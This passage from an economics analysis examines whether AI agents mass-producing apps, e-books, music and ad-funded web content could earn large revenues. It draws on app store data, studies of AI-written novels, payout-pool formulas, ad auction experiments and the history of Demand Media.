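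There is decent evidence that attention is scarce. In 2025, the average person used 34 apps a month and about ten a day, according to *The State of the Mobile Market in 2026* (gamedevreports, 2026), which summarises figures from the research company Sensor Tower. Time spent in apps rose by only 1.1 percent per person, and total downloads rose by 0.8 percent. Mobidictum's *Year of apps takeover?* (2026) reports that new releases grew by 25 percent that year. The contrast is even clearer for games. 9to5Mac reports that Google Play received 45.9 percent more new games in 2025 than in 2024, while game downloads there fell by 7.3 percent. On the App Store, new games rose by 11.4 percent and downloads fell by 5.7 percent. However, Steam, a store for computer games, had 8.4 percent more releases and 6 percent more downloads.

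People do make time for an app they want badly enough. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in three years, faster than any other mobile app. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. That is still only a little over one percent of all time spent in apps, but it suggests that people's attention is not completely used up.

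Low quality is also a plausible explanation. Most developers wouldn't spend six months building an app without some reason to expect users, but if it takes a weekend, they can publish an idea they would once have dropped. Many of the extra apps may be experiments or hobby projects that nobody tried to promote. Promotion matters a lot because few people browse to the bottom of a search page, and advertising is expensive. The phone app that Bottleneck Labs handed to an AI agent gained five users in a day, even though the agent improved the code.

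Suppose that 10,000 decent new apps appeared each month before the surge. If all the extra apps are junk, the decent ones should keep nearly all of their users. If the extra apps are just as good but have to share the same attention, the decent apps should lose users to them. Researchers could test these two explanations by comparing the app ranked 1,000th or 5,000th among each month's newcomers before and after 2025. The share of apps with under ten ratings can't distinguish between them, because it would rise either way.

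An experiment would be better still. A store could pick new apps at random, show them prominently for a month, and count how many people installed them and kept using them. If most people deleted the apps within a week, quality would be the likely problem. If they kept the apps, the store could check whether similar apps it hadn't promoted lost users. A matching loss would point to limited demand, and no loss would mean the promoted apps had only needed to be found.

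The study covers barely a year of agent-built apps and follows each one for three months, which may be too short for a good app to spread by word of mouth. If quality was the main problem, use of new apps should start to rise as agents improve. For now, both explanations are probably partly right, with junk accounting for many of the apps that nobody uses and limited attention making it hard for the rest to grow.

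Ratings and downloads also don't measure revenue. A free game with a million downloads can lose money, while a tool for piano tuners with 200 subscribers paying $50 a month takes in $120,000 a year and might never get ten ratings. The study doesn't cover software that companies buy for their staff or build for themselves, where a product with few users can be worth a lot. Data on what people spent can help show whether the new apps earned more than their use suggests.

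### Spending grew, mostly on AI assistants

People spent $167 billion on apps in 2025, about 10 percent more than the year before, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Spending on apps other than games rose by 21 percent and exceeded spending on games for the first time. The total covers purchases through Apple's and Google's stores, including taxes and the stores' fees, but leaves out Android stores in China.

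Growth in spending has slowed in 2026. Spending reached $43.5 billion in the first quarter, up 9 percent, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Global IAP revenue hits $43.5B in Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, people spent $24.4 billion outside games and $19.2 billion on games, according to 9to5Mac's *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2 as games fell 4.5%* (2026), which works out to an overall rise of about 5 percent. Third-quarter spending was $45 billion, up 4.4 percent, while downloads rose only 0.1 percent, according to 吳's *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (2026). Spending for the first nine months totals about $132 billion.

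Some of the slowdown comes from people paying outside the app stores. Spending in the US App Store fell by 6 percent in the second quarter, its first drop in the ten years that Sensor Tower has tracked it. Sensor Tower attributed most of the drop to Apple's legal fight with Epic Games, which let developers send customers to outside payment pages, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple reportedly saw US App Store spending fall for the first time* (2026). Bain's *Gaming Report* (2026) cites an estimate that mobile games took in about $17 billion through direct sales last year. The demand ceiling for apps is therefore somewhat higher than the store totals suggest, and the fall in spending on games may be smaller than it looks.

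Most of the growth in app store revenue seems to come from AI assistants. Revenue from generative AI apps rose by 103 percent in the year to the third quarter. Sensor Tower expected AI apps to take in just over $4 billion in the first half of 2026, 36 percent more than in the previous six months, so they probably earned about $1.5 billion a quarter in late 2025. Doubling that adds roughly $1.5 billion, compared with a total increase of $1.9 billion, though the categories may not match exactly.

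Very little of this money is available to a newcomer. More than 200,000 apps now mention AI in their descriptions, but ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google Gemini account for nearly 90 percent of the time people spend in AI assistant apps. ChatGPT alone took about 60 percent of generative AI revenue in the second quarter, 9to5Mac reports, and in the third it became the world's highest-earning app. An agent that builds a new app on another company's model would compete with that company for users.

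### A few apps earn most of the money

App revenue was already very uneven before coding agents arrived. The top one percent of publishers took 91 percent of it in the first half of 2022, although their share had been shrinking for three years, according to *91% of App Revenue Comes from the Top 1% of Publishers* (Cruz, 2022). They had only 79 percent of downloads. The average download therefore earned less for a small publisher, so counting downloads probably overstates what new apps earn.

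A single app can still earn a billion dollars in a year. Eighteen did in 2025, half of them games, according to TweakTown's *Mobile apps made $3.8 billion more than games in 2025*. Appfigures' *September Was a Mixed Month for Streamers* (2025) reports that the ten highest-earning apps collected $1.3 billion after fees in one month, an average of about $1.6 billion each per year at that rate. Tencent, the biggest seller of mobile games, took in about $8 billion across all its titles, slightly under 5 percent of all spending on apps. These sums are far larger than anything earned on Upwork or Fiverr. But if a few hits earn most of the money, a seller can't count on getting a hit by publishing more apps.

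The best evidence on what new apps earn comes from *State of Subscription Apps 2026*, a report by RevenueCat, which handles subscriptions for app developers. The report covers more than 115,000 apps with over $16 billion in revenue. The top quarter of them increased their monthly subscription revenue by at least 80 percent in a year, while the bottom quarter lost a third or more. Launches of subscription apps rose from about 2,000 a month in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *RevenueCat Data Shows Subscription App Growth Concentrating at the Top*. Apps released before 2020 still collect 69 percent of all subscription revenue, though some of that lead is to be expected because they have had years to build up subscribers.

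Only 4.6 percent of new subscription apps reach $10,000 a month in revenue within two years. At that rate, a seller who launched 1,000 of them would have 46 that reached it. If each brought in exactly $10,000 a month, they would gross about $5.5 million a year. One big success could multiply that total, but it might also be lower. The 4.6 percent rate comes from apps that launched before most of the recent surge, when they had fewer rivals. A thousand apps from the same seller would also be likely to overlap. If forty of them were habit trackers, each new one would take many of its sales from the others, which economists call cannibalisation.

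## Do more books and songs bring in more money?

Researchers can track the daily income of each e-book, which they can't do with apps. Novels also suit an AI agent producing in bulk, because they need no servers, updates or customer support and cost almost nothing to list on Amazon.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published e-books in popular genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. A major publisher gave them each title's daily sales on Amazon. They ran the full text of every book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. In one book out of five, Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text. None of these books told buyers whether they contained AI writing.

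### More novels, less money for each

The table shows how the sample grew between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026.

| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Titles released so far | × 38.3 |
| Titles that sold at least one copy in the quarter | × 19.2 |
| Copies sold in the quarter | × 7.3 |
| Revenue in the quarter | × 8.9 |

Revenue per selling title fell to about 46 percent of its starting level, and copies per selling title fell to 38 percent. Revenue per copy rose by about a fifth, so the new novels don't seem to have started a price war. The average title earned less because it had fewer buyers, as in the app stores.

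These multiples overstate the growth. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it leaves out the older novels readers were also buying, and in the first quarter of that year it held nothing more than three months old. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the sample's catalogue would have grown 13-fold by early 2026. It actually grew 38.3-fold, which means quarterly releases averaged about three times their first-quarter level.

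The drop to 46 percent is also hard to interpret. Many novels sell best soon after release, so average revenue per title can fall just because a larger share of the books in the sample are older.

Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that gave every book the same amount of time to sell. They added each book's pre-orders to its sales in the first 90 days after release, then compared books released in 2023 with books released in 2025. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no detected AI text. The second result matters more, because many unpopular AI novels could lower the overall average without reducing any human author's sales.

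Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell. Something other than AI could also have reduced sales of new novels. The researchers' main evidence against this comes from the genre that covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror, where AI arrived last and was used least. Books in that genre with no AI text earned 35 percent more in 2025 than in 2023. But this is only one genre, and readers may have wanted more fantasy that year.

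The researchers also ranked the sampled books in each genre by sales. Books with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places in the genres where AI-heavy books were rarest, and about 63 percent where they were most common. Part of this difference is expected, because AI-heavy books would take more of the top places as their share of the catalogue grew, even if every book had the same chance. But AI-heavy books did reach the top, which we wouldn't expect if readers ignored them completely.

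For an individual seller, the figures are more encouraging. AI-heavy books made up 20 percent of titles and 11.3 percent of launch revenue, while books with no AI text made up 62.9 percent of titles and 72.5 percent of revenue. An AI-heavy book therefore earned about half as much, on average, as one with no AI text. That still favors a seller who can produce ten AI-heavy books in the time a human author needs to write one. But the researchers left out books that never rose above about 1.5 millionth place in Amazon's sales ranking, so the average AI novel probably earns less than the sample suggests.

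### Two hundred novels or eight

The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues describes two AI-assisted authors whose earnings differed widely. One, known as Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or fewer than 250 per book. At an illustrative price of $4 a copy, the whole catalogue would have grossed about $200,000.

The highest-earning author identity in the sample grossed $1.7 million from eight AI-heavy titles within about a year, or more than $200,000 per title. The best-selling book among the top earners sold 80,431 copies in its first 12 months, more than all of Hart's novels combined, and grossed $643,000.

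Publishing more books gives a seller more chances at a hit. The top earners' success isn't evidence that writing eight books is better than writing 200, because the researchers picked out those authors after seeing the sales. Many other authors with eight books presumably earned very little.

Suppose each new novel has a one in 1,000 chance of earning $500,000 and otherwise earns $200. A seller with 200 novels would earn about $140,000 on average, but 82 percent of such sellers would have no hit and earn only $40,000. With 10,000 novels, a seller could expect about ten hits and $7 million. An AI agent could publish many more novels than a human author, which would give it many more chances at a hit.

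The calculation assumes that the novels don't affect one another's chances, but they compete for the same 25 places in a top 25 and for the same readers. Someone who finishes two romances a week won't finish 20 because the same seller published more. As the seller fills a niche, its new novels therefore take more of their sales from its earlier ones. Moving into other genres delays this, but each genre has its own limit.

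Publishing under several pen names involves a similar trade-off. Readers who liked one book often look for another by the same author, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that a prolific AI pen name might build a following this way. An author who uses 21 names has to win readers for each one, although separate names may make it easier to sell in different genres.

The most successful AI-heavy books may also be close substitutes for existing books. The researchers measured how much of each text was made up of rare expressions, which they defined as strings of at least five words that appeared in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. These expressions made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy books, compared with 37.7 percent in the top 50 with no AI text. The overlap doesn't show that anyone copied a particular book.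 But if familiar phrasing helps sell these books, they may be competing for readers with the books they resemble.

Most people who tried AI didn't become mass producers. Of 824 authors the researchers could follow after their first AI-heavy book, 385 released another, and 287 of those published more books per month than before. The most productive quarter of the 385 released about 60 percent of the group's later AI-heavy books. Hart's pace would now be harder to match from one account because Amazon has limited publishing to two titles a week, according to HON.jp News Blog's *KDPでの出版が週2点までに制限など 日刊出版ニュースまとめ 2026.09.25* (2026).

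Even the $1.7 million overstates what the author received, because Amazon takes its share first. At a 70 percent royalty, about $1.2 million would be left. But an author who also writes under other names may have earned more. Grossing a billion dollars a year would take nearly 600 author identities, each doing as well as the best one in the sample.

### Readers gained a little

New books can benefit readers even if they bring in little extra revenue. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, studied e-books on Amazon across all categories. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, and more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Average use fell, but the number of modestly used books rose.

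The two economists described their methods in detail in a May version of the paper, then called *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They couldn't see sales, so they measured a book's use by its number of ratings, adjusted for how long it had been out. To detect AI, they tested 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books. AI books received about 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month.

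Much of this gap reflects who uses AI. Authors who had been less successful before ChatGPT were more likely to adopt it, and new authors used it most. When comparing books written with and without AI by the same author, the gap was only 35 to 40 percent as large. Books by an agent with good judgement about plots and readers might therefore do better than the average AI book. But the increase in releases had no detectable effect on the 200 most-used new books in each category each month. The improvement came further down the rankings, where books earn much less.

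To estimate what readers gained, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. In the simplest version of their model, the surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^δ)

where δ measures the appeal of each book and the sum runs over all the books on offer. Every new book adds something to the sum, but the logarithm makes each addition worth less than an equal one before it. A book with very low appeal adds almost nothing in any case.

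The version they used also lets books substitute more closely for each other than for other ways to spend time and money. On that basis, AI books raised consumer surplus from each year's new releases by 0.44 percent in 2023, 3.26 percent in 2024 and 7.23 percent in 2025. The 2025 gain ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how willing readers are to swap one book for another.

The estimate was once much higher. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. By May, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gave roughly 5 percent for the releases of 2023 to 2025 and 10 percent if releases stayed at their peak. The newest abstract gives no number and says that AI books raised consumer surplus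 "only modestly". These versions don't all measure the same thing, since the January figure described a long-run situation and the later 7 percent compared one year's books with and without AI. Even so, the estimate has changed too much for the January figure to be reliable.

The two studies' findings about human authors seem to conflict, but both could be true. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the use of human-written books stayed about the same, and that authors active before ChatGPT released more books than before. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI text earned less. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, which gives a good picture of the typical book. Average revenue depends much more on bestsellers, so it can fall while the typical book, which never earned much, does about as well as before. The studies also cover different genres, and a count of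 ratings doesn't measure income.

AI authors might lose sales if readers learned to recognise their books, but there is little sign of this yet. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers said they suspected AI had written the book in only 4.4 percent of the reviews, and many of those were about books on generative AI. The book that drew the most suspicion still had an average rating of 4.1 stars.

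### How a payout pool divides the money

Many novels earn part of their income from subscriptions. Readers pay a monthly fee for Kindle Unlimited and can read as many of the included books as they like. Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ in October 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Amazon rebrands Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+*). Amazon pays authors from a payout pool, a fixed sum that a platform divides among sellers according to their share of use.

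Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* explains that an author's earnings depend on their share of all the pages that subscribers read or listen to. If subscribers read U pages by one seller and R pages by everyone else, the seller earns

pool × U / (U + R)

Authorlink quotes an example in which a pool of $10 million is divided among 100 million pages read. An author whose 100-page book is read to the end 100 times accounts for 10,000 of those pages and earns $1,000, or ten cents a page. The real rate is far lower, at about half a cent a page according to Breed's *KU or wide, and how I'd decide*, so an author earns about $1.50 when a reader finishes a 300-page novel.

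The next table uses invented figures of roughly the right size: a monthly pool of $60 million and 12 billion pages by other authors.

| Seller's pages a month | Share of reading | Seller's income | Rate per page | Gain from a million more pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 1% | $0.6 million | 0.50 cents | $4,900 |
| 1.2 billion | 9% | $5.5 million | 0.45 cents | $4,130 |
| 12 billion | 50% | $30 million | 0.25 cents | $1,250 |
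| 108 billion | 90% | $54 million | 0.05 cents | $50 |

When the seller's pages grow ninefold, from 12 billion to 108 billion, its income less than doubles. The seller can't get more than $60 million, however many pages subscribers read, because U / (U + R) is never greater than one.

The last column follows from the formula for marginal revenue in a market with rivals, P(1 − s/e), where P is the price, s is the seller's share and e is the price elasticity of demand. Total spending is fixed here, so e = 1, and one more page read adds the current rate times (1 − s) to the seller's income. For a seller with half of all reading, that is half the rate Amazon pays for the page.

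The table assumes that the seller's books make subscribers read more. If subscribers instead have a fixed amount of reading time, every page the seller gains is one that another author loses. Total reading stays at 12 billion pages and the rate stays at half a cent, so the seller's income rises in proportion to its pages. It reaches $30 million at 6 billion pages and stops at $60 million, when subscribers read only the seller's books. The truth is probably between these two cases, and the seller can't earn more than $60 million in either.

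Publishing a book doesn't by itself earn anything from the pool. If subscribers read a new novel instead of an older one by the same seller, U doesn't change, and neither does the seller's income. But in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon pays only the first time a subscriber reads a given page. A fan who rereads a novel five times brings in no more than one who reads it once, so the author needs another book to earn more from that fan.

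### The size of Amazon's pool

Amazon reports that Kindle Unlimited authors earned $67.0 million in June 2026, which is about $800 million a year. At that rate, a single seller that wrote every page read in the program would earn less than a billion dollars a year from it. One percent of the total is about $8 million a year. At half a cent a page, earning that would take more than five million complete readings of a 300-page novel each year, over a hundred times the number of copies Hart reportedly sold.

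The size of the pool can change, since Amazon reviews it every month. According to Written Word Media's *KDP Global Fund Payouts*, it grew from $2.5 million in July 2014, the service's first month, to $58.1 million in June 2025. The June 2026 figure is 15 percent higher than that. Reading on Kindle has also grown. Keith (2026), in *Amazon introduces a completely redesigned Kindle family*, reports three years of double-digit growth and more than 720 billion pages read in 2025, including pages from books that people bought.

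Between June 2022 and June 2025, the pool grew by 34 percent, while monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose much faster. The rate per page in the United States fell by only about 6 percent, because it depends on how much people read rather than how many books they can choose from. Authors whose readers kept reading them as much as before lost very little. Those who lost out were authors whose readers switched to something else and new authors who never found readers.

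Subscriptions may make that switch easier, because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles to genres with few. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than AI-heavy books in both groups, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles. The researchers compared only eight genres, so other differences between the genres could explain the smaller lead, and they don't claim that subscriptions caused it.

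### Songs share a much larger pool

Music streaming services such as Spotify mostly use the same formula, with streams in place of pages. A service sets aside a large part of its subscription and advertising revenue, often around two thirds, and divides this pool among record labels, distributors and publishers by share of listening. They pass some of it on to musicians. The pool grows when more people subscribe or the service raises its prices, but not when musicians upload more songs.

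Unlike Kindle Unlimited, music services pay for repeat plays. A listener who plays one song 100 times generates 100 payable streams, so a hit can keep earning from the same fans for years. A large catalogue therefore matters less than it does for novels. An unpopular song earns next to nothing, and some services set a minimum number of streams below which a track earns nothing.

Some services divide the money differently. SoundCloud, for example, pays many independent artists from the fees of the subscribers who listen to them. A seller whose songs played all day in a few accounts would gain much less under this system, because it could collect no more than those subscribers paid. The total available to all sellers would be the same.

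Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the uploads are one day's new music, while the streams cover everything on the service, including decades of old favourites. New songs by humans also get a small share of all streams. Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks either, so they might do better on other services. But Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that were still true, genuine streams of AI tracks would make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams on the service.

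Spotify's payout pool is far larger than Amazon's. Spotify said it paid the music industry about $10 billion in 2024, so a seller would need about 10 percent of that to collect a billion dollars. If AI tracks earned 1 to 3 percent of the pool, their sellers together would receive $100 million to $300 million a year. People currently upload AI tracks to Deezer at a rate of about 33 million a year. If $300 million were split equally among that many tracks, each would earn about $9.

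## How much advertising money can one publisher earn?

Readers and listeners pay for novels and songs, directly or through subscriptions, but a website or video channel can be free and earn money from advertisers. Since an AI agent can produce articles and videos for almost nothing, it might try to publish huge numbers of them and sell the advertising space.

### How much advertisers spend

WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) put world advertising revenue at $1.3 trillion this year, excluding US political ads. The research firm WARC expects $1.34 trillion, up 11.9 percent, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). A billion dollars is less than 0.1 percent of either figure, compared with 27 percent of all client spending on Upwork.

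Most advertising money goes to a few companies. WARC expects Alphabet (the owner of Google and YouTube), Amazon and Meta to take 59.7 percent of advertising spending outside China, or $659.6 billion. WPP Media estimates their share at 57.6 percent, up from 43.8 percent five years ago, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026). The 25 largest sellers of advertising collect about three quarters of advertising revenue worldwide.

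That leaves roughly $325 billion for everyone else, and a publisher would need about 0.3 percent of it to earn a billion dollars. Independent publishers may receive somewhat more than the $325 billion, because Google shares some of its revenue with the websites and video makers that carry its ads. But the consulting firm Madison & Wall expects traditional publishers' advertising revenue to fall by 2.1 percent this year while the whole market grows by 11 percent, according to The Media Leader's *AI is ‘supporting rather than disrupting’ increasingly concentrated ad market growth*.

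### Why more pages don't bring in more advertising

Axios reports that for decades, advertising grew at about the same rate as the world economy. It has grown faster since the pandemic, and its share of world GDP, roughly one percent, is now the highest since WPP's records began in 1999. That share is only slightly above the previous peak in 2000, even though people published an enormous number of new web pages and videos in between.

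Suppose a shop makes $100 on each mattress, before advertising costs. If one in 10,000 people who see its ad buys a mattress because of it, the shop can afford to pay up to $10 per thousand views. If publishers then double the number of pages on the web but people read no more than before, the shop sells no more mattresses, so it has no reason to spend more on ads.

Advertisers also spend more where people have more money. They will spend about $1,395 per person in the United States this year but $13 in India, according to WARC.

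The total can still grow. Axios mentions several reasons why it has: companies can measure the results of digital ads better, millions of small businesses now advertise, and AI-powered recommendations keep people on platforms for longer. New AI companies are also advertising heavily. A publisher could add to the total by getting people to spend more time reading, but if it only drew readers away from other sites, it would mostly be taking those sites' income.

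### What happens in an ad auction

Many platforms sell advertising space by auction. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes one such auction at a large Android app store in Asia. When someone searches the store, it ranks the eligible ads by auction and puts the winners above the ordinary results. An advertiser pays only if the user installs its app. The store uses a generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays just enough to keep its place. In the simplest version, that amount is the bid of the advertiser ranked just below.

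Suppose five advertisers bid $10, $8, $5, $3 and $2 per install. If the store shows one ad, the highest bidder wins and pays $8. If it shows two, the second-highest bidder also wins and pays $5, which lowers the average price to $6.50. The table shows the store's revenue in two cases. In the first, users install 100 advertised apps in total, split equally among the ads, however many ads they see. In the second, each additional ad brings another 100 installs.

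| Ads shown | Average price | Revenue, 100 installs in total | Revenue, 100 installs per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.00 | $800 | $800 |
| 2 | $6.50 | $650 | $1,300 |
| 3 | $5.33 | $533 | $1,600 |
| 4 | $4.50 | $450 | $1,800 |

If installs don't grow, every extra ad reduces revenue, because the store has to accept lower bids for the same number of installs. Even if installs grow as fast as the number of ads, the fourth ad adds only a quarter as much revenue as the first.

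A store that controls all the ad space can stop at one ad. Independent publishers have less reason to limit their ads because, as with any small seller, most of the loss when extra ads lower prices falls on their rivals.

In a 66-day experiment with more than five million users, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan tested the effect of extra ads. The store randomly assigned users to see one to six ads per search. The table sets the one-ad group's revenue at 100. The last column divides revenue by the number of ads users saw, allowing for the slight rise in searches.

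| Ads per search | Revenue per user | Apps installed per user | Revenue per ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.19 | 100 |
| 2 | 116 | 3.15 | 58 |
| 3 | 125 | 3.13 | 40 |
| 4 | 130 | 3.10 | 32 |
| 5 | 138 | 3.06 | 27 |
| 6 | 143 | 3.03 | 24 |

Showing six times as many ads raised revenue by only 43 percent. If demand for ads had a constant elasticity, this result would imply a value of about 1.25. Users also installed 5 percent fewer apps in total and were slightly less likely to search the store on a given day. For searches where ads rarely led to an install, extra ads brought in no extra revenue, and showing three or four earned less than showing one.

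Revenue per ad fell partly because people pay less attention to ads further down the page, not only because prices fell. Only about 5 percent of the store's users saw the extra ads, so advertisers had little reason to change their bids. They might have bid less if the store had shown everyone six ads.

### Two hundred billion page views

At $5 per thousand page views, a publisher needs 200 billion views to earn a billion dollars a year, or about 550 million views a day. If it had a billion regular readers, each would have to open 200 of its pages a year.

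The $5 is a round figure, and actual rates vary a lot with the reader's country and the subject of the page. Demand Media, once the best-known mass producer of web articles, earned considerably more per view. In 2011, its content and media division took in $193 million while its sites received 10.38 billion page views, according to *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views* (2012). That is about $18.60 per thousand views, though some of the money came from supplying content to newspapers. Earning a billion dollars would take 54 billion views at that rate, about five times as many as the company had, and 500 billion views at $2 per thousand.

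### The rise and fall of Demand Media

Demand Media, founded in 2006, tried to do with freelancers roughly what an AI agent could now do alone. It used algorithms to find questions people typed into search engines and turned them into writing assignments. According to Nieman Lab, it often paid about $15 per article and assigned one only if it expected advertising revenue to cover the cost. Its best-known site, eHow, published instructions for everyday tasks.

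Demand Media's writers produced two million articles in one year, according to an analyst quoted in Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011). The company's revenue reached $253 million in 2010, including income from a business that registered web addresses. It listed on the stock market in early 2011, and investors soon valued it at over $2 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*.

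A month before Demand Media's listing, Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) warned that Google could bury the company's pages in its search results whenever it wanted. In February 2011, Google introduced Panda, a ranking change that favored pages it considered higher quality. By April, outside firms estimated that Google's changes had cut traffic to Demand Media's sites by as much as 40 percent, according to a Variety article quoted in *Variety com publishes epic fail the rise and fall of Demand Media* (2013). The company said these estimates greatly overstated the damage, but its shares fell 38 percent in two weeks.

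Demand Media's revenue didn't fall straight away. Total revenue grew by 28 percent in 2011, to $324.9 million, and page views rose by 26 percent. In the first half of 2013, the company took in $201.7 million, a rate of about $400 million a year, again including web addresses (Demand Media, 2014). But by then its audience was shrinking. The Benton Institute reports that eHow's monthly US visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013. The company blamed a drop in advertising revenue at the end of 2013 mainly on fewer visitors from search engines (*Demand reports registrar revenue increases 12 in 4Q*, 2014).

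The decline was easier to see in the company's accounts after it split off the web address business in 2014. Service revenue, which includes advertising, fell from $152.5 million in the first nine months of 2013 to $108.4 million in the same period of 2014 (Demand Media, 2014). It fell to $60.0 million in the same period of 2015, according to Demand Media's next set of accounts, a drop of 61 percent in two years.

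Panda probably wasn't the only cause, given how long revenue held up. But the company depended on one search engine for much of its audience, and publishing more articles couldn't protect it from changes to that engine.

Getting the articles written for free wouldn't have saved the company either. Two million articles at $15 each cost about $30 million, roughly a fifth of the content and media division's 2010 revenue. An AI agent could have avoided almost all of that cost, but it would have needed the same visitors from Google.

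### When the search engine answers the question

A publisher can now lose search visitors even if its pages keep their rankings. When Google's AI writes an answer above the links, many people have no reason to open a page, and the publisher earns nothing from their searches. The simple questions that Demand Media's writers answered are among the easiest for AI to answer.

Searches are increasing, but publishers don't seem to be benefiting. In October, Forrester (2026) reported that Google's investments in conversational search were driving its fastest growth in queries for five years. Publishers' advertising revenue is falling, but it was under pressure long before chatbots. Upwork and Fiverr both blame changes in search for sending them fewer visitors. This is more direct evidence that search now sends some websites less traffic, but both companies sell services rather than articles. None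 of this evidence shows how many visits publishers have lost to AI answers.

Advertisers are starting to pay for space beside AI answers. WPP Media expects this spending to grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to more than $100 billion by 2030. Much of this year's growth is money that advertisers used to spend on ordinary search ads, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). The company that runs the search engine can therefore keep earning from a search even if no publisher gets a visit.

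### Each new customer costs more

A publisher that loses its visitors from search could try to replace them by buying ads. This rarely works at $5 per thousand views, because a visitor who reads three pages brings in only 1.5 cents. A seller of apps or other products may earn much more from each customer, so it can afford to advertise, though it usually wins the easiest customers first.

Waisman and Gordon (2023), in *Multi-cell experiments for marginal treatment effect estimation of digital ads*, set out the advertiser's problem. The advertiser chooses what fraction ν of its target audience to reach, and its profit is

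δ × S(ν) − κ(ν)

where S(ν) is the number of purchases, δ is the value of each one, and κ(ν) is the cost of the ads. The two economists expect κ to rise faster and faster as ν grows, because each additional person is harder to reach than the one before. The advertiser should stop when the next person's expected purchases are worth no more than the cost of reaching them.

The usual experiment compares people who could see an ad with people who couldn't. It measures the average effect on those who saw the ad, which can show whether a campaign paid for itself but not whether a larger one would earn more. Waisman and Gordon therefore propose running several experiments at once with different budgets per person. In simulations based on a Facebook campaign, their method led to better decisions about how many people to reach.

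Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) provide the best large-scale evidence on costs in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*. They ran 70,909 experiments on live Facebook and Instagram campaigns. In each, they randomly withheld the ads from some users for a week, then counted how many more purchases came from users who could see the ads. This avoids crediting an ad with customers who would have bought anyway.

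| Advertisers | Median cost of an extra customer |
|---|---|
| All | $38.16 |
| Below-median recent spending on Meta ads | $12.37 |
| Above-median recent spending on Meta ads | $74.06 |

The median larger spender paid six times as much for an extra customer as the median smaller spender. An advertiser that earned $50 from each customer would profit at the lower cost and lose money at the higher one.

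Wernerfelt and colleagues say the gap is consistent with diminishing returns, but they didn't test the cause. They compared different companies, not the same company at different budgets, so we can't infer how quickly any one seller's costs would rise. Larger advertisers may sell more expensive products or be so well known that many people would buy without seeing an ad. The study also missed purchases that Meta couldn't track, so the true costs are probably somewhat lower than estimated.

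Suppose a budgeting app earns $60 from each customer over the time they use it, after running costs. The first customer costs $10 to win through ads, and the cost of winning the next one rises by $1 with every thousand customers.

| Customers | Cost of the next one | Average cost | Total spent on ads | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20 | $15.00 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| 25,000 | $35 | $22.50 | $562,500 | $937,500 |
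| 50,000 | $60 | $35.00 | $1,750,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 75,000 | $85 | $47.50 | $3,562,500 | $937,500 |
| 100,000 | $110 | $60.00 | $6,000,000 | $0 |

The seller should stop at 50,000 customers, where the next customer costs as much to win as that customer brings in. The average cost is still only $35 at that point, so a seller that looked only at the average would probably keep spending. Going on to 75,000 would cut its profit by a quarter.

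A better product can raise this limit a great deal. If each customer brought in $120, the best size would be 110,000 customers and the profit would be about $6 million, nearly five times as much. Cheaper programming doesn't change the best size, because the seller pays for it once, however many people use the app. If an AI agent built the app for nothing, the seller would save $200,000 but would still stop at 50,000 customers.

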